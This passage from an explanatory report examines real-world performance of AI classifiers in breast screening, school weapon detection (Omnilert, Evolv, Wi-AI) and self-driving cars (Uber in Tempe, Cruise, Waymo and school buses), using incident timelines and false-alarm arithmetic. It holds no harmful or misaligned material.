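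The Swedish procedure also added little work at the next stage. It led to 83 more recalls (8%) over about 20 months, and the Malmö unit that read the mammograms also examined the women it recalled. Sweden was short of radiologists' reading time, and the AI directly reduced how much of it was needed. The English trusts were mostly short of CT scans and appointments, and faster reporting did not provide more of them.

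The choice of outcome also affected the verdicts. LungIMPACT would have counted as a success if judged only on reporting time, which fell by more than a quarter. MASAI's clearest gains, in cancers found and readings saved, were also measured at or near the reading stage. Its results on interval cancers, which matter more to the women, are less certain. Neither trial set out to measure deaths.

Several changes may explain why MASAI did better than the older CAD programmes. Transpara's developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations. In the trial, it showed marks on only the riskiest 30% or so of examinations, so radiologists had fewer false marks to dismiss. The radiologists also knew the risk scores and concentrated second readings on the riskiest group. MASAI tested all of these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

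MASAI tested one classifier with one type of mammography machine, and the sixteen radiologists who read its mammograms all worked at a single unit. Fourteen of them had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and less experienced readers might raise more false alarms or miss more cancers when reading alone. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists who come to see the AI as safe may rely on it too much. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in breast screening, according to Lund University. Their records of interval cancers could show whether the results hold with other machines and radiologists.

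## Weapon detectors in schools

In the Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found cancer in about six of every 1,000 women. A gun in view of a school camera is far rarer, and a false alarm can bring armed police to a group of teenagers. Many American schools have still bought weapon detectors. Some use software that searches security-camera footage for visible guns. Others use entrance scanners that sense metal and other materials on people walking through. At least one Pennsylvania school has tried using Wi-Fi signals to find hidden weapons.

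### How camera software flags a gun

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells Gun Detect, software that runs on a school's existing cameras. The company says more than 600 schools use it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Baltimore County, Maryland, introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its public schools by spring 2024. An alert there goes through four steps.

1. The software searches camera images for people and the objects around them, and estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun.
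2. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images and decide whether to forward them.
3. Safety staff at the school district's central office validate or cancel the forwarded alert.
4. If they validate it, they notify the police. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more.

Principals and other staff receive the alert at the same time as the central office. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes these copies as "for awareness purposes".

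### False alarms when guns are very rare

A hypothetical district has 7,000 cameras, each running ten hours a day for 180 school days a year, for a total of 12.6 million camera-hours. If the software raises one false alarm per 10,000 camera-hours, a school with a single camera would wait more than five years for one, on average, but the district would get 1,260 a year, or seven every school day. If three guns a year come into view and the software flags all of them, there would be 420 false alarms for each real gun. Only about 0.24% of alarms would be correct, a figure known as the positive predictive value.

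Half of the alerts would be true only if the software raised just one false alarm in every 4.2 million camera-hours, which is more than 2,300 school years of footage from a single camera.

An ordinary benchmark can't measure false alarm rates this low. If the software checks one image a second, one false alarm in 10,000 hours is one in 36 million images. On a benchmark with 100,000 gun-free images, software with a rate a hundred times higher would have about a three in four chance of raising no false alarms. Consecutive images from a fixed camera are also nearly identical, so even a large benchmark may contain few different scenes.

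Figures from Baltimore County suggest that the invented example is plausible. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, a state watchdog, investigated the system in November 2025. It found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police, The Baltimore Banner reported. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged before alerts were forwarded to staff. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required a call to the police.

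Not all of the other 2,499 alerts in every 2,500 were mistakes. As Matthews points out, some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. The inspector general's percentages also don't count guns the software missed, and a call to the police doesn't mean there was a gun.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The table uses the school district's timeline.

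| Time | Event | Minutes after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review | 0 |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a county police representative review the alert and cancel it | 1 to 2 |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours | 13 |
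| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | 19 |

Police drew their guns on Allen, who was unarmed. He told a local television station that officers made him kneel and handcuffed him (WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

The alert set off an armed response 11 minutes after the people responsible for checking it had correctly dismissed it. According to the inspector general's report, the principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Anyone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and hearing from police that officers had cleared the school grounds.

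Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. A cancellation has to reach all of them. If each recipient had a 98% chance of noticing it, independently of the others, there would be a 26% chance that at least one missed it. The 98% is an invented figure, and most people who miss a cancellation won't call the police, but each added recipient increases the chance that someone will.

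The information also changed as people passed it on. The central office had a cancelled software alert, while the officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. An officer could not tell from that description that the report began with software or that three people had already rejected it. According to WMAR, the inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

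### Why the software raised the alert

A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. Allen, who said police had shown him the picture, disagreed and said it "looked like a bag of chips."

The inspector general concluded that the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand set off the detector. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. According to Matthews, the way the object reflected light also contributed. People hold guns like that, but students hold phones, snacks and drinks like that all day, so the pose is much weaker evidence of a gun in a school than it might be in a collection of pictures with many guns.

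Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and noted that the software analyses moving objects without considering race or gender. But software that ignores race can still make more errors about some groups, for instance if the contrast between an object and the hand holding it affects the result. A stronger test would compare the number of false alarms for each group with how often its members pass the cameras. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not answer.

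### Allegations in the lawsuit

Allen and three other students sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, summarises the complaint in *Omnilert*. The alert, the cancellation and the principal's call are not in serious dispute, since the district published them itself. The following claims come from the complaint, and no court has ruled on them:

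- The software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present, and Omnilert's own reviewers missed the error.
- The principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether the alert was still active.
- At least six police cars arrived with eight officers, who handcuffed and searched all four students.
- One officer said afterwards, "It's the Omnilert," and another thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

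The last two points come from the account of the complaint in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). If an officer did make the remark about running away, it suggests that the evening could have been much worse.

Fewer than 1% of the alerts that Omnilert forwarded required the police. If the software often gave those alerts scores as high as 90%, the scores were not accurate probabilities, and a reviewer or principal who took them literally would greatly overestimate the danger.

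*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) also quotes the complaint's claim that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols". That claim seems too strong for the system as a whole, because the district had a rule for validating and cancelling alerts, and its safety staff followed it. But the inspector general found weaknesses in the procedures for cancelled alerts. Investigators also heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not confirm this because the district supplied no attendance logs.

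### What "worked as intended" covers

Omnilert and the district both said that the technology had worked as intended, which is true in a narrow sense. Omnilert built the software to flag possible guns for people to review, a design that allows for some wrong flags. The software flagged an object, Omnilert forwarded the images, and the district's reviewers cancelled the alert within two minutes.

The statement doesn't mention the notifications, which are also part of the product. Omnilert's system sent the alert to the principal's phone with a video, whose enlarged image could distract from the later cancellation. The district had chosen to send unreviewed alerts to people who could call the police. Using reviewers to catch false alarms works only if nobody acts before they decide or against their decision.

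One remedy is to notify principals only after the central office has validated an alert. If the gun at Kenwood had been real, this would have delayed the principal's warning by a minute or two, which could matter to a principal who needs to lock the doors. The inspector general recommended milder changes. These were to reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same display, and train executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had already retrained all administrators.

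The Lawyers' Committee wants the dispatch system to log cancellations automatically and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers. These changes would rely less on people remembering their training. They might still have failed at Kenwood, where the resource officer called a local precinct, unless the officer had said that the report came from Omnilert.

### Antioch High School, 22 January 2025

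Nine months before the Kenwood incident, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, wounded others and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert software did not detect his handgun before he fired. The gun was reportedly not visible from the camera's position.

Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the shooting, sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed the system, on 1 May 2026 (WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*). He argues in the complaint that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit detection. No court has ruled on that claim yet. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes the case as one of the first major legal challenges over AI gun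 detection in American schools.

Camera software can detect a gun only while it is in view, so a gun in a bag or under a jacket cannot be detected until someone takes it out. Even then, it may be very small in the image. If a camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and covers a strip of cafeteria 12 metres across, an 18-centimetre handgun seen from the side is about 29 pixels long. At twice the distance, it is about 14 pixels long. A hand, a table or another student can also easily hide it.

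A benchmark in which every picture shows a gun would not include cases like Antioch's. A system could have 99% sensitivity on such a benchmark and still miss most of the guns that people bring into a school.

Changing the alert threshold would have been a poor remedy for either failure. In Nashville, the gun was out of the cameras' view, so a lower threshold would not have detected it and would have added false alarms elsewhere. Nashville needed a camera with a better view or some other way of finding the gun. A higher threshold might have prevented the Kenwood alert in Baltimore County, but the software would then have missed more of the guns that were in view. The county needed its cancellation of the alert to reach everyone.

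### Scanners for hidden weapons

Entrance scanners can detect guns that cameras can't. One such scanner, Evolv Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects on people who walk through it, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). More than 800 American schools had one by late 2024.

In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv of falsely advertising that its Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and need 70% less labour than metal detectors. The FTC said that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 one scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. Evolv settled the case, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement bars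 Evolv from misrepresenting the scanners' accuracy and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts.

After the stabbing, the school raised the scanner's sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. The 50% is probably the share of people scanned who set off a false alarm. If it were the share of alarms that were false, the other half would have been real weapons, a very high number for a school. With 1,500 students arriving each morning, staff would have to check about 750 of them instead of 375.

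A trial in the New York subway produced a much lower rate. Police scanned 2,749 people at 20 stations over 30 days and had 118 false alarms, or 4.29% (ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*). At that rate, a school of 1,500 students would have about 64 false alarms a morning. The settings may have differed, and students carry more laptops and binders than most train passengers, so a school can't rely on the subway's false alarm rate.

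The scanners found no guns in the trial, but that is almost no evidence of whether they can detect them. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 people scanned had one.

### A detector based on Wi-Fi signals

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested Wi-AI, a system meant to find hidden guns without cameras or checkpoints. Its maker, CurvePoint, grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Small sensors near the entrance measure how people and the things they carry alter the radio waves around them, and software looks for patterns associated with a weapon. *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) reports that CurvePoint expected 15 school districts to take part in its pilot.

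By November 2026 the school had switched the system off. The system had trouble distinguishing weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). A binder and a gun may produce similar signals. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency".

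The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, and its superintendent said the system was "not near" that. Even 95% would have been a poor target, because if 2,000 students arrive at a school each morning and two carry weapons, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would stop about 100 unarmed students a day.

Smith called Hempfield a test site "rather than an operational deployment", which is fair. The school found the problem in its own building with its own students before it relied on the system, and it will get its money back. It kept its OpenGate walk-through detectors, and in September 2026 the district decided to buy more for all five of its elementary schools for $121,000 (WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026)).

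### The case for the detectors

False alarms are acceptable if people can dismiss them quickly and a missed gun could lead to several deaths. In the invented district above, reviewing 1,260 false alarms at two minutes each would take 42 hours a year, which is very little for a district of that size. On this view, an alert that is right less than 1% of the time can still be worth having. The Indian eye-screening programme also accepted many false flags, because the next step was an examination that did little harm.

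This argument depends on how many false alarms get past the reviewers. If one in 500 did, the invented district would send armed police to about five groups of innocent people every two years, compared with six real guns in the same period.

Defenders can also point to guns found. An AI system in one school district identified six real firearms, according to *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026). In Baltimore County, Councilman Julian Jones said that officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the district's statement gives no details. Six guns could be an impressive result, but judging it would require knowing how many guns the system missed in the same period, how many false alarms it raised, and whether someone would have noticed the six anyway.

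Others say the detectors deter people from bringing weapons. Granite School District in Utah called its Evolv scanners an "effective deterrent" and reported a "strong correlation" between their introduction and a drop in weapons on campus. The district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and another $250,000 a year for security staff. The New York mayor's office made a similar argument about scanners in the subway, and the police noted that there had been no shootings at the stations in the trial (amNewYork). But a month without a shooting at 20 stations would be normal without scanners too.

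### Data that would test deterrence and earlier response

A fall in the number of weapons found can mean that students bring fewer weapons, that they bring them in through another door, or that the scanners miss more. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by anonymously surveying students about whether they have carried a weapon at school, both before and after installation and in similar schools without detectors. Randomly choosing which schools get detectors first, as the Saudi sepsis trial did with hospital wards, would make the comparison much stronger.

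Shootings are too rare to serve as the outcome in a trial of weapon detectors. Suppose that one school in 10,000 has a shooting each year and that detectors prevent half of them. With 5,000 schools in each group, there would be an average of one shooting every two years without detectors and one every four years with them. The trial would have to run for about a century to detect the difference reliably.

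Earlier response is easier to study, because every real gun in a school provides some evidence. Districts could record when the gun first came into view of a camera, when the software raised an alert, when a reviewer validated it and when police arrived. They would also need to record when a person first reported the gun by other means, since the benefit is the time between the software's report and the person's. The records must also include guns that the software missed, or the average benefit would cover only its successes. At Kenwood, reviewers took up to two minutes and police arrived six minutes after the principal's report, which gives a rough estimate of eight minutes in total. That could be soon enough to stop a student who is showing a gun to friends, but much too late to stop one who draws it and fires immediately.

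In March 2026, lawmakers in at least three states were considering bills to require weapon detection at the entrances of all public schools, according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). No state could equip every school on the same day, so a state that passed such a law could equip its schools in random order and collect these data during the rollout.

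## Object recognition in self-driving cars

The software in a self-driving car has far less time to act than the reviewers at Kenwood High School, who took up to two minutes to cancel a false alert. At 45 mph a car covers 20 metres every second, so the software may have only two or three seconds to recognise an object, predict where it will go and apply the brakes. Investigators have reconstructed two collisions with pedestrians in detail, one in Arizona in 2018 and one in San Francisco in 2023. In both, the car's sensors detected the pedestrian several seconds before the car hit her.

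### From sensors to brakes

A typical self-driving car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with pulses of laser light. Its software repeats the following steps many times a second.

1. It detects that something occupies a region of space near the car.
2. It gives the object a label, such as "vehicle", "pedestrian", "bicycle" or "other".
3. It links the object to earlier detections, which gives a speed and a direction.
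4. It predicts the object's path from its label and its past movement.
5. It plans a path and speed for the car that avoid the predicted paths of other objects.
6. It sends commands to the steering, accelerator and brakes.

A benchmark of separate images only scores each image's label on its own, but the later steps in a self-driving car's software need an object's label to stay the same long enough to be useful.

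Suppose a pedestrian is in view for four seconds and the software labels her ten times a second. One classifier gets the first eight labels wrong and the other 32 right. A second classifier gets every fifth label wrong. Both score 80%. If the software needs one second of consistent labels to predict that she will cross the road, it can make that prediction after 1.8 seconds with the first classifier, but never with the second, which gets at most four labels in a row right.

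The software needs a second or so of history because its instruments are noisy. If each position measurement has a typical error of 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two measurements a tenth of a second apart has a typical error of about 1.4 metres per second. That is roughly walking pace, so the software could not tell a walking person from a stationary one. With measurements one second apart, the error falls to about 0.14 metres per second.

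### The crash in Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's data. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

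| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
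| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres away, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. But whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. After most changes it treated her as stationary, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

A stable label would not have been enough to predict the woman's path if the label was wrong. The software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. When the label stayed the same for a moment, as it did 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software therefore predicted that she would continue up the road beside the car. Several seconds of sideways movement might have overridden this assumption, but the software discarded its record of her movement each time the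 label changed.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it consistently labelled that person a pedestrian and measured their movement.

Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. They had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Neither the mileage nor the crash record measured how the software would respond to someone pushing a bicycle across the road at night.

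### What each second was worth

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. The Uber car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second, 2.6 seconds before impact. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, about 9 metres per second squared, which gives a stopping distance of 22 metres. Uber had limited the software to 7 metres per second squared, which raises the distance to 28 metres. Each second of delay before braking added about 20 metres, almost as much as the 22 metres needed for the braking itself.

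The next table shows what would have happened if the brakes had come on fully at various moments. The distances come from adding up the recorded speeds.

| Full braking begins | Distance left | Result at Uber's limit | Result at the car's full capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 seconds before impact | 50 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 1.5 seconds | 28 m | Just stops | Stops in time |
| 1.2 seconds | 22 m | Hits her at 17 mph | Just stops |
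| 0.7 seconds | 13 m | Hits her at 29 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 0.2 seconds | 4 m | Hits her at 37 mph | Hits her at 36 mph |

The car actually hit her at 39 mph. An impact at 17 mph has about a fifth of the energy.

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. By the end of it, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

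Removing the one-second braking delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. At the limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach even its permitted maximum braking. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. To stop within all its limits, the car needed about 42 metres and had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The radar had detected her 3.4 seconds before that point, but the software kept changing its classification of her during that time.

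The limits and the delay were meant to reduce the harm from false alarms. But they also slowed the car's response to true alarms, so it depended more on recognizing objects early, which the software did badly.

### The factory brakes and the operator

Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever it was driving the car. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

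Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system switched on. The system would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In many cases it did not need to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so the real result might have been worse.

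The operator, who was the last safeguard, spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching closely, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. The NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the video it had of its operators.

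The software also did not warn the operator when the emergency began. Its alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most people who had been looking at a phone.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid a collision. The company also made the Volvo's emergency braking available again and put a second operator back in the car.

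### The Cruise collision in San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, set off from a traffic light beside a human-driven Nissan. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

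Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timeline with one from a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct.

*Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, from IoT M2M Council, says Exponent found that the Cruise car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan until the Nissan hit her. The car would therefore have scored full marks for this period on a benchmark that tested only its labels. About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But it did not consider whether two other road users might collide, so the Cruise car kept accelerating.

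The woman entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. She was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph. Exponent calculated that braking as she entered the lane would have avoided the collision. This is plausible, because an emergency stop at that speed takes only about 4 metres once the brakes are on. The software sent the braking command about half a second after she entered the lane, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

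By then Cruise's software was recognising her as a pedestrian only intermittently, but it braked because it had detected an unidentified obstacle that might be a person. Uber's software had treated unidentified objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Cruise's approach was safer because it did not depend on classifying the object correctly.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. Exponent attributed this to three errors, according to Carrier Management (2024). The software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. It classified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over rather than stay where it was.

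Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a camera on the car's left side throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. The car made its final stop only because its wheel was slipping against her body, and the software treated the slipping as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving.

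Cruise employees described expecting the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact with phrases such as "insane hypothetical". Few developers would have had test data for a person thrown from one car under another. But Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again, because it had recent evidence that a pedestrian had been hit and had then lost track of that person. Such a rule would cover many rare situations that nobody has foreseen. It would also make cars sometimes block traffic after harmless bumps, and San Francisco officials were already complaining about Cruise cars obstructing roads and emergency crews. Even so, waiting a minute for a person to look at the video seems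 a minor delay after a possible collision with a pedestrian.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not told state officials that the car moved forward after the first impact.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers must generally stop and wait until the signals end. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, records that a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus on 22 September 2025 and then drove around it while students were getting off. The agency, which is the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October.

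Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles in December. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars had stopped or begun to stop for the bus, as they should. But Waymo had also designed them not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then calculated that they were blocking the bus and drove on to clear its path.

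The cars had recognised the bus and correctly decided to wait. But an update to the prediction step triggered a rule that was sensible in other situations, and the rule overrode that decision. The faulty release would have passed a test that checked only whether the car recognised a school bus, or only whether it began to stop.

Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. That month, Austin ISD, a Texas school district, sent the company a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listing 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, although some of those cars may not have had the correction yet.

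School Transportation News reported that the district's total had reached 24 violations by mid-January 2026. That was five more in about eight weeks, a lower rate than 1.5 a week, but schools were closed for part of that time, so the drop is only weak evidence that the correction helped.

### What investigators found in 2026

One of the January incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January. The car stopped for a school bus and sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

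In Austin the software referred an uncertain case to a person, as designers often want a classifier to do. The reviewer was wrong, and the car followed the answer when it would have done better to stay cautious and wait. The failure at Kenwood was different, because the reviewers there were right but someone acted on the alert anyway.

Five vehicles with human drivers also passed that bus illegally. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, has said the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). That may be true, but five human violations at one stop can't establish it, since nobody counted how many drivers stop properly at other buses.

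Unlike one driver's carelessness, a software fault is present in every car running the same release. Shared software also makes correction faster. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, faster than any campaign could improve human driving.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number is not public. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026.

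NHTSA's finding means that the correction did not end the problem, but it may still have helped. The repair was finished about nine weeks after the faulty release arrived, and the new inquiry began about 50 weeks after that. If there had been 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the correction, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes, like the wrong answer from Michigan. The NTSB's final report might separate these incidents from the rest, but Koopman expected it to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

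Waymo has had similar trouble in other unusual situations. In May 2026 it recalled software because, on faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In November it issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some had driven into closed freeway lanes, and some had not stayed stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026).

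In the cases involving the buses, the floods and the police officers, the car's first reaction was at least partly right, but it failed in what it did next. A test has to continue until the situation is over to catch this kind of failure.

### Waymo's crash rates against human drivers

Waymo's overall safety record appears to be good. When it announced the school-bus recall, the company said its cars had about 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week.

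Comparisons of this kind divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare the result with an estimated rate for human drivers. Kusano and colleagues did this for 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human operator. This is much better than simply counting crashes, because a fleet that drives more can have more crashes even if it is safer. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the study's main limits in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. The result depends on how the researchers estimate the human rate, and it applies only to the places, roads and conditions in which Waymo drove. Waymo also supplied the mileage data and took part in the analysis, so independent researchers would need to repeat it.

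Records of human driving also have gaps. A driver who scrapes a post may tell nobody, while a driverless car records the contact. These gaps would make human drivers look safer than they are, so the comparison can be unfair to Waymo as well as to people.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers at this scale. If human drivers averaged one fatal crash every 100 million miles, an equally safe fleet would have a 37% chance of having none in its first 100 million miles. The chance of having none would fall to 5% at about 300 million miles.

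Waymo's cars could have a good crash rate while illegally passing stopped school buses, because those passes caused no collisions. Austin and Atlanta together recorded 25 violations in about three months, or roughly 100 a year at that pace. If, hypothetically, one illegal pass in 10,000 injured a child, there would be about one injury per century. Crash statistics would take too long to reveal the fault, but Waymo's engineers identified it within weeks after noticing that the cars were passing stopped school buses more often.

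Driving past stopped school buses is a fault that matters, even if it has little effect on injuries. Nobody knows the true risk of each pass, but it is likely to be far higher when children are crossing. In one Austin incident, the car moved off while a student was in the road. The number of passes would also grow with the fleet. One can reasonably accept that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers do and still insist that they wait for school buses.

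### When compliance data can serve as an evaluation

Much of the public evidence about self-driving cars comes from reports that companies must file. Lin and colleagues argue that regulators collect these reports to monitor companies, and that the reports can't show which system is safer without further assumptions. Their paper sets out four ways in which a correct count can support a wrong conclusion, but presents no new safety data.

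- The event may not represent the ability in question. California required companies to report how often a test car's self-driving system disengaged. A cautious operator who takes over early produces more disengagements, but may make the testing safer.
- The count may lack a denominator. NHTSA's national crash reports do not come with the miles each company drove.
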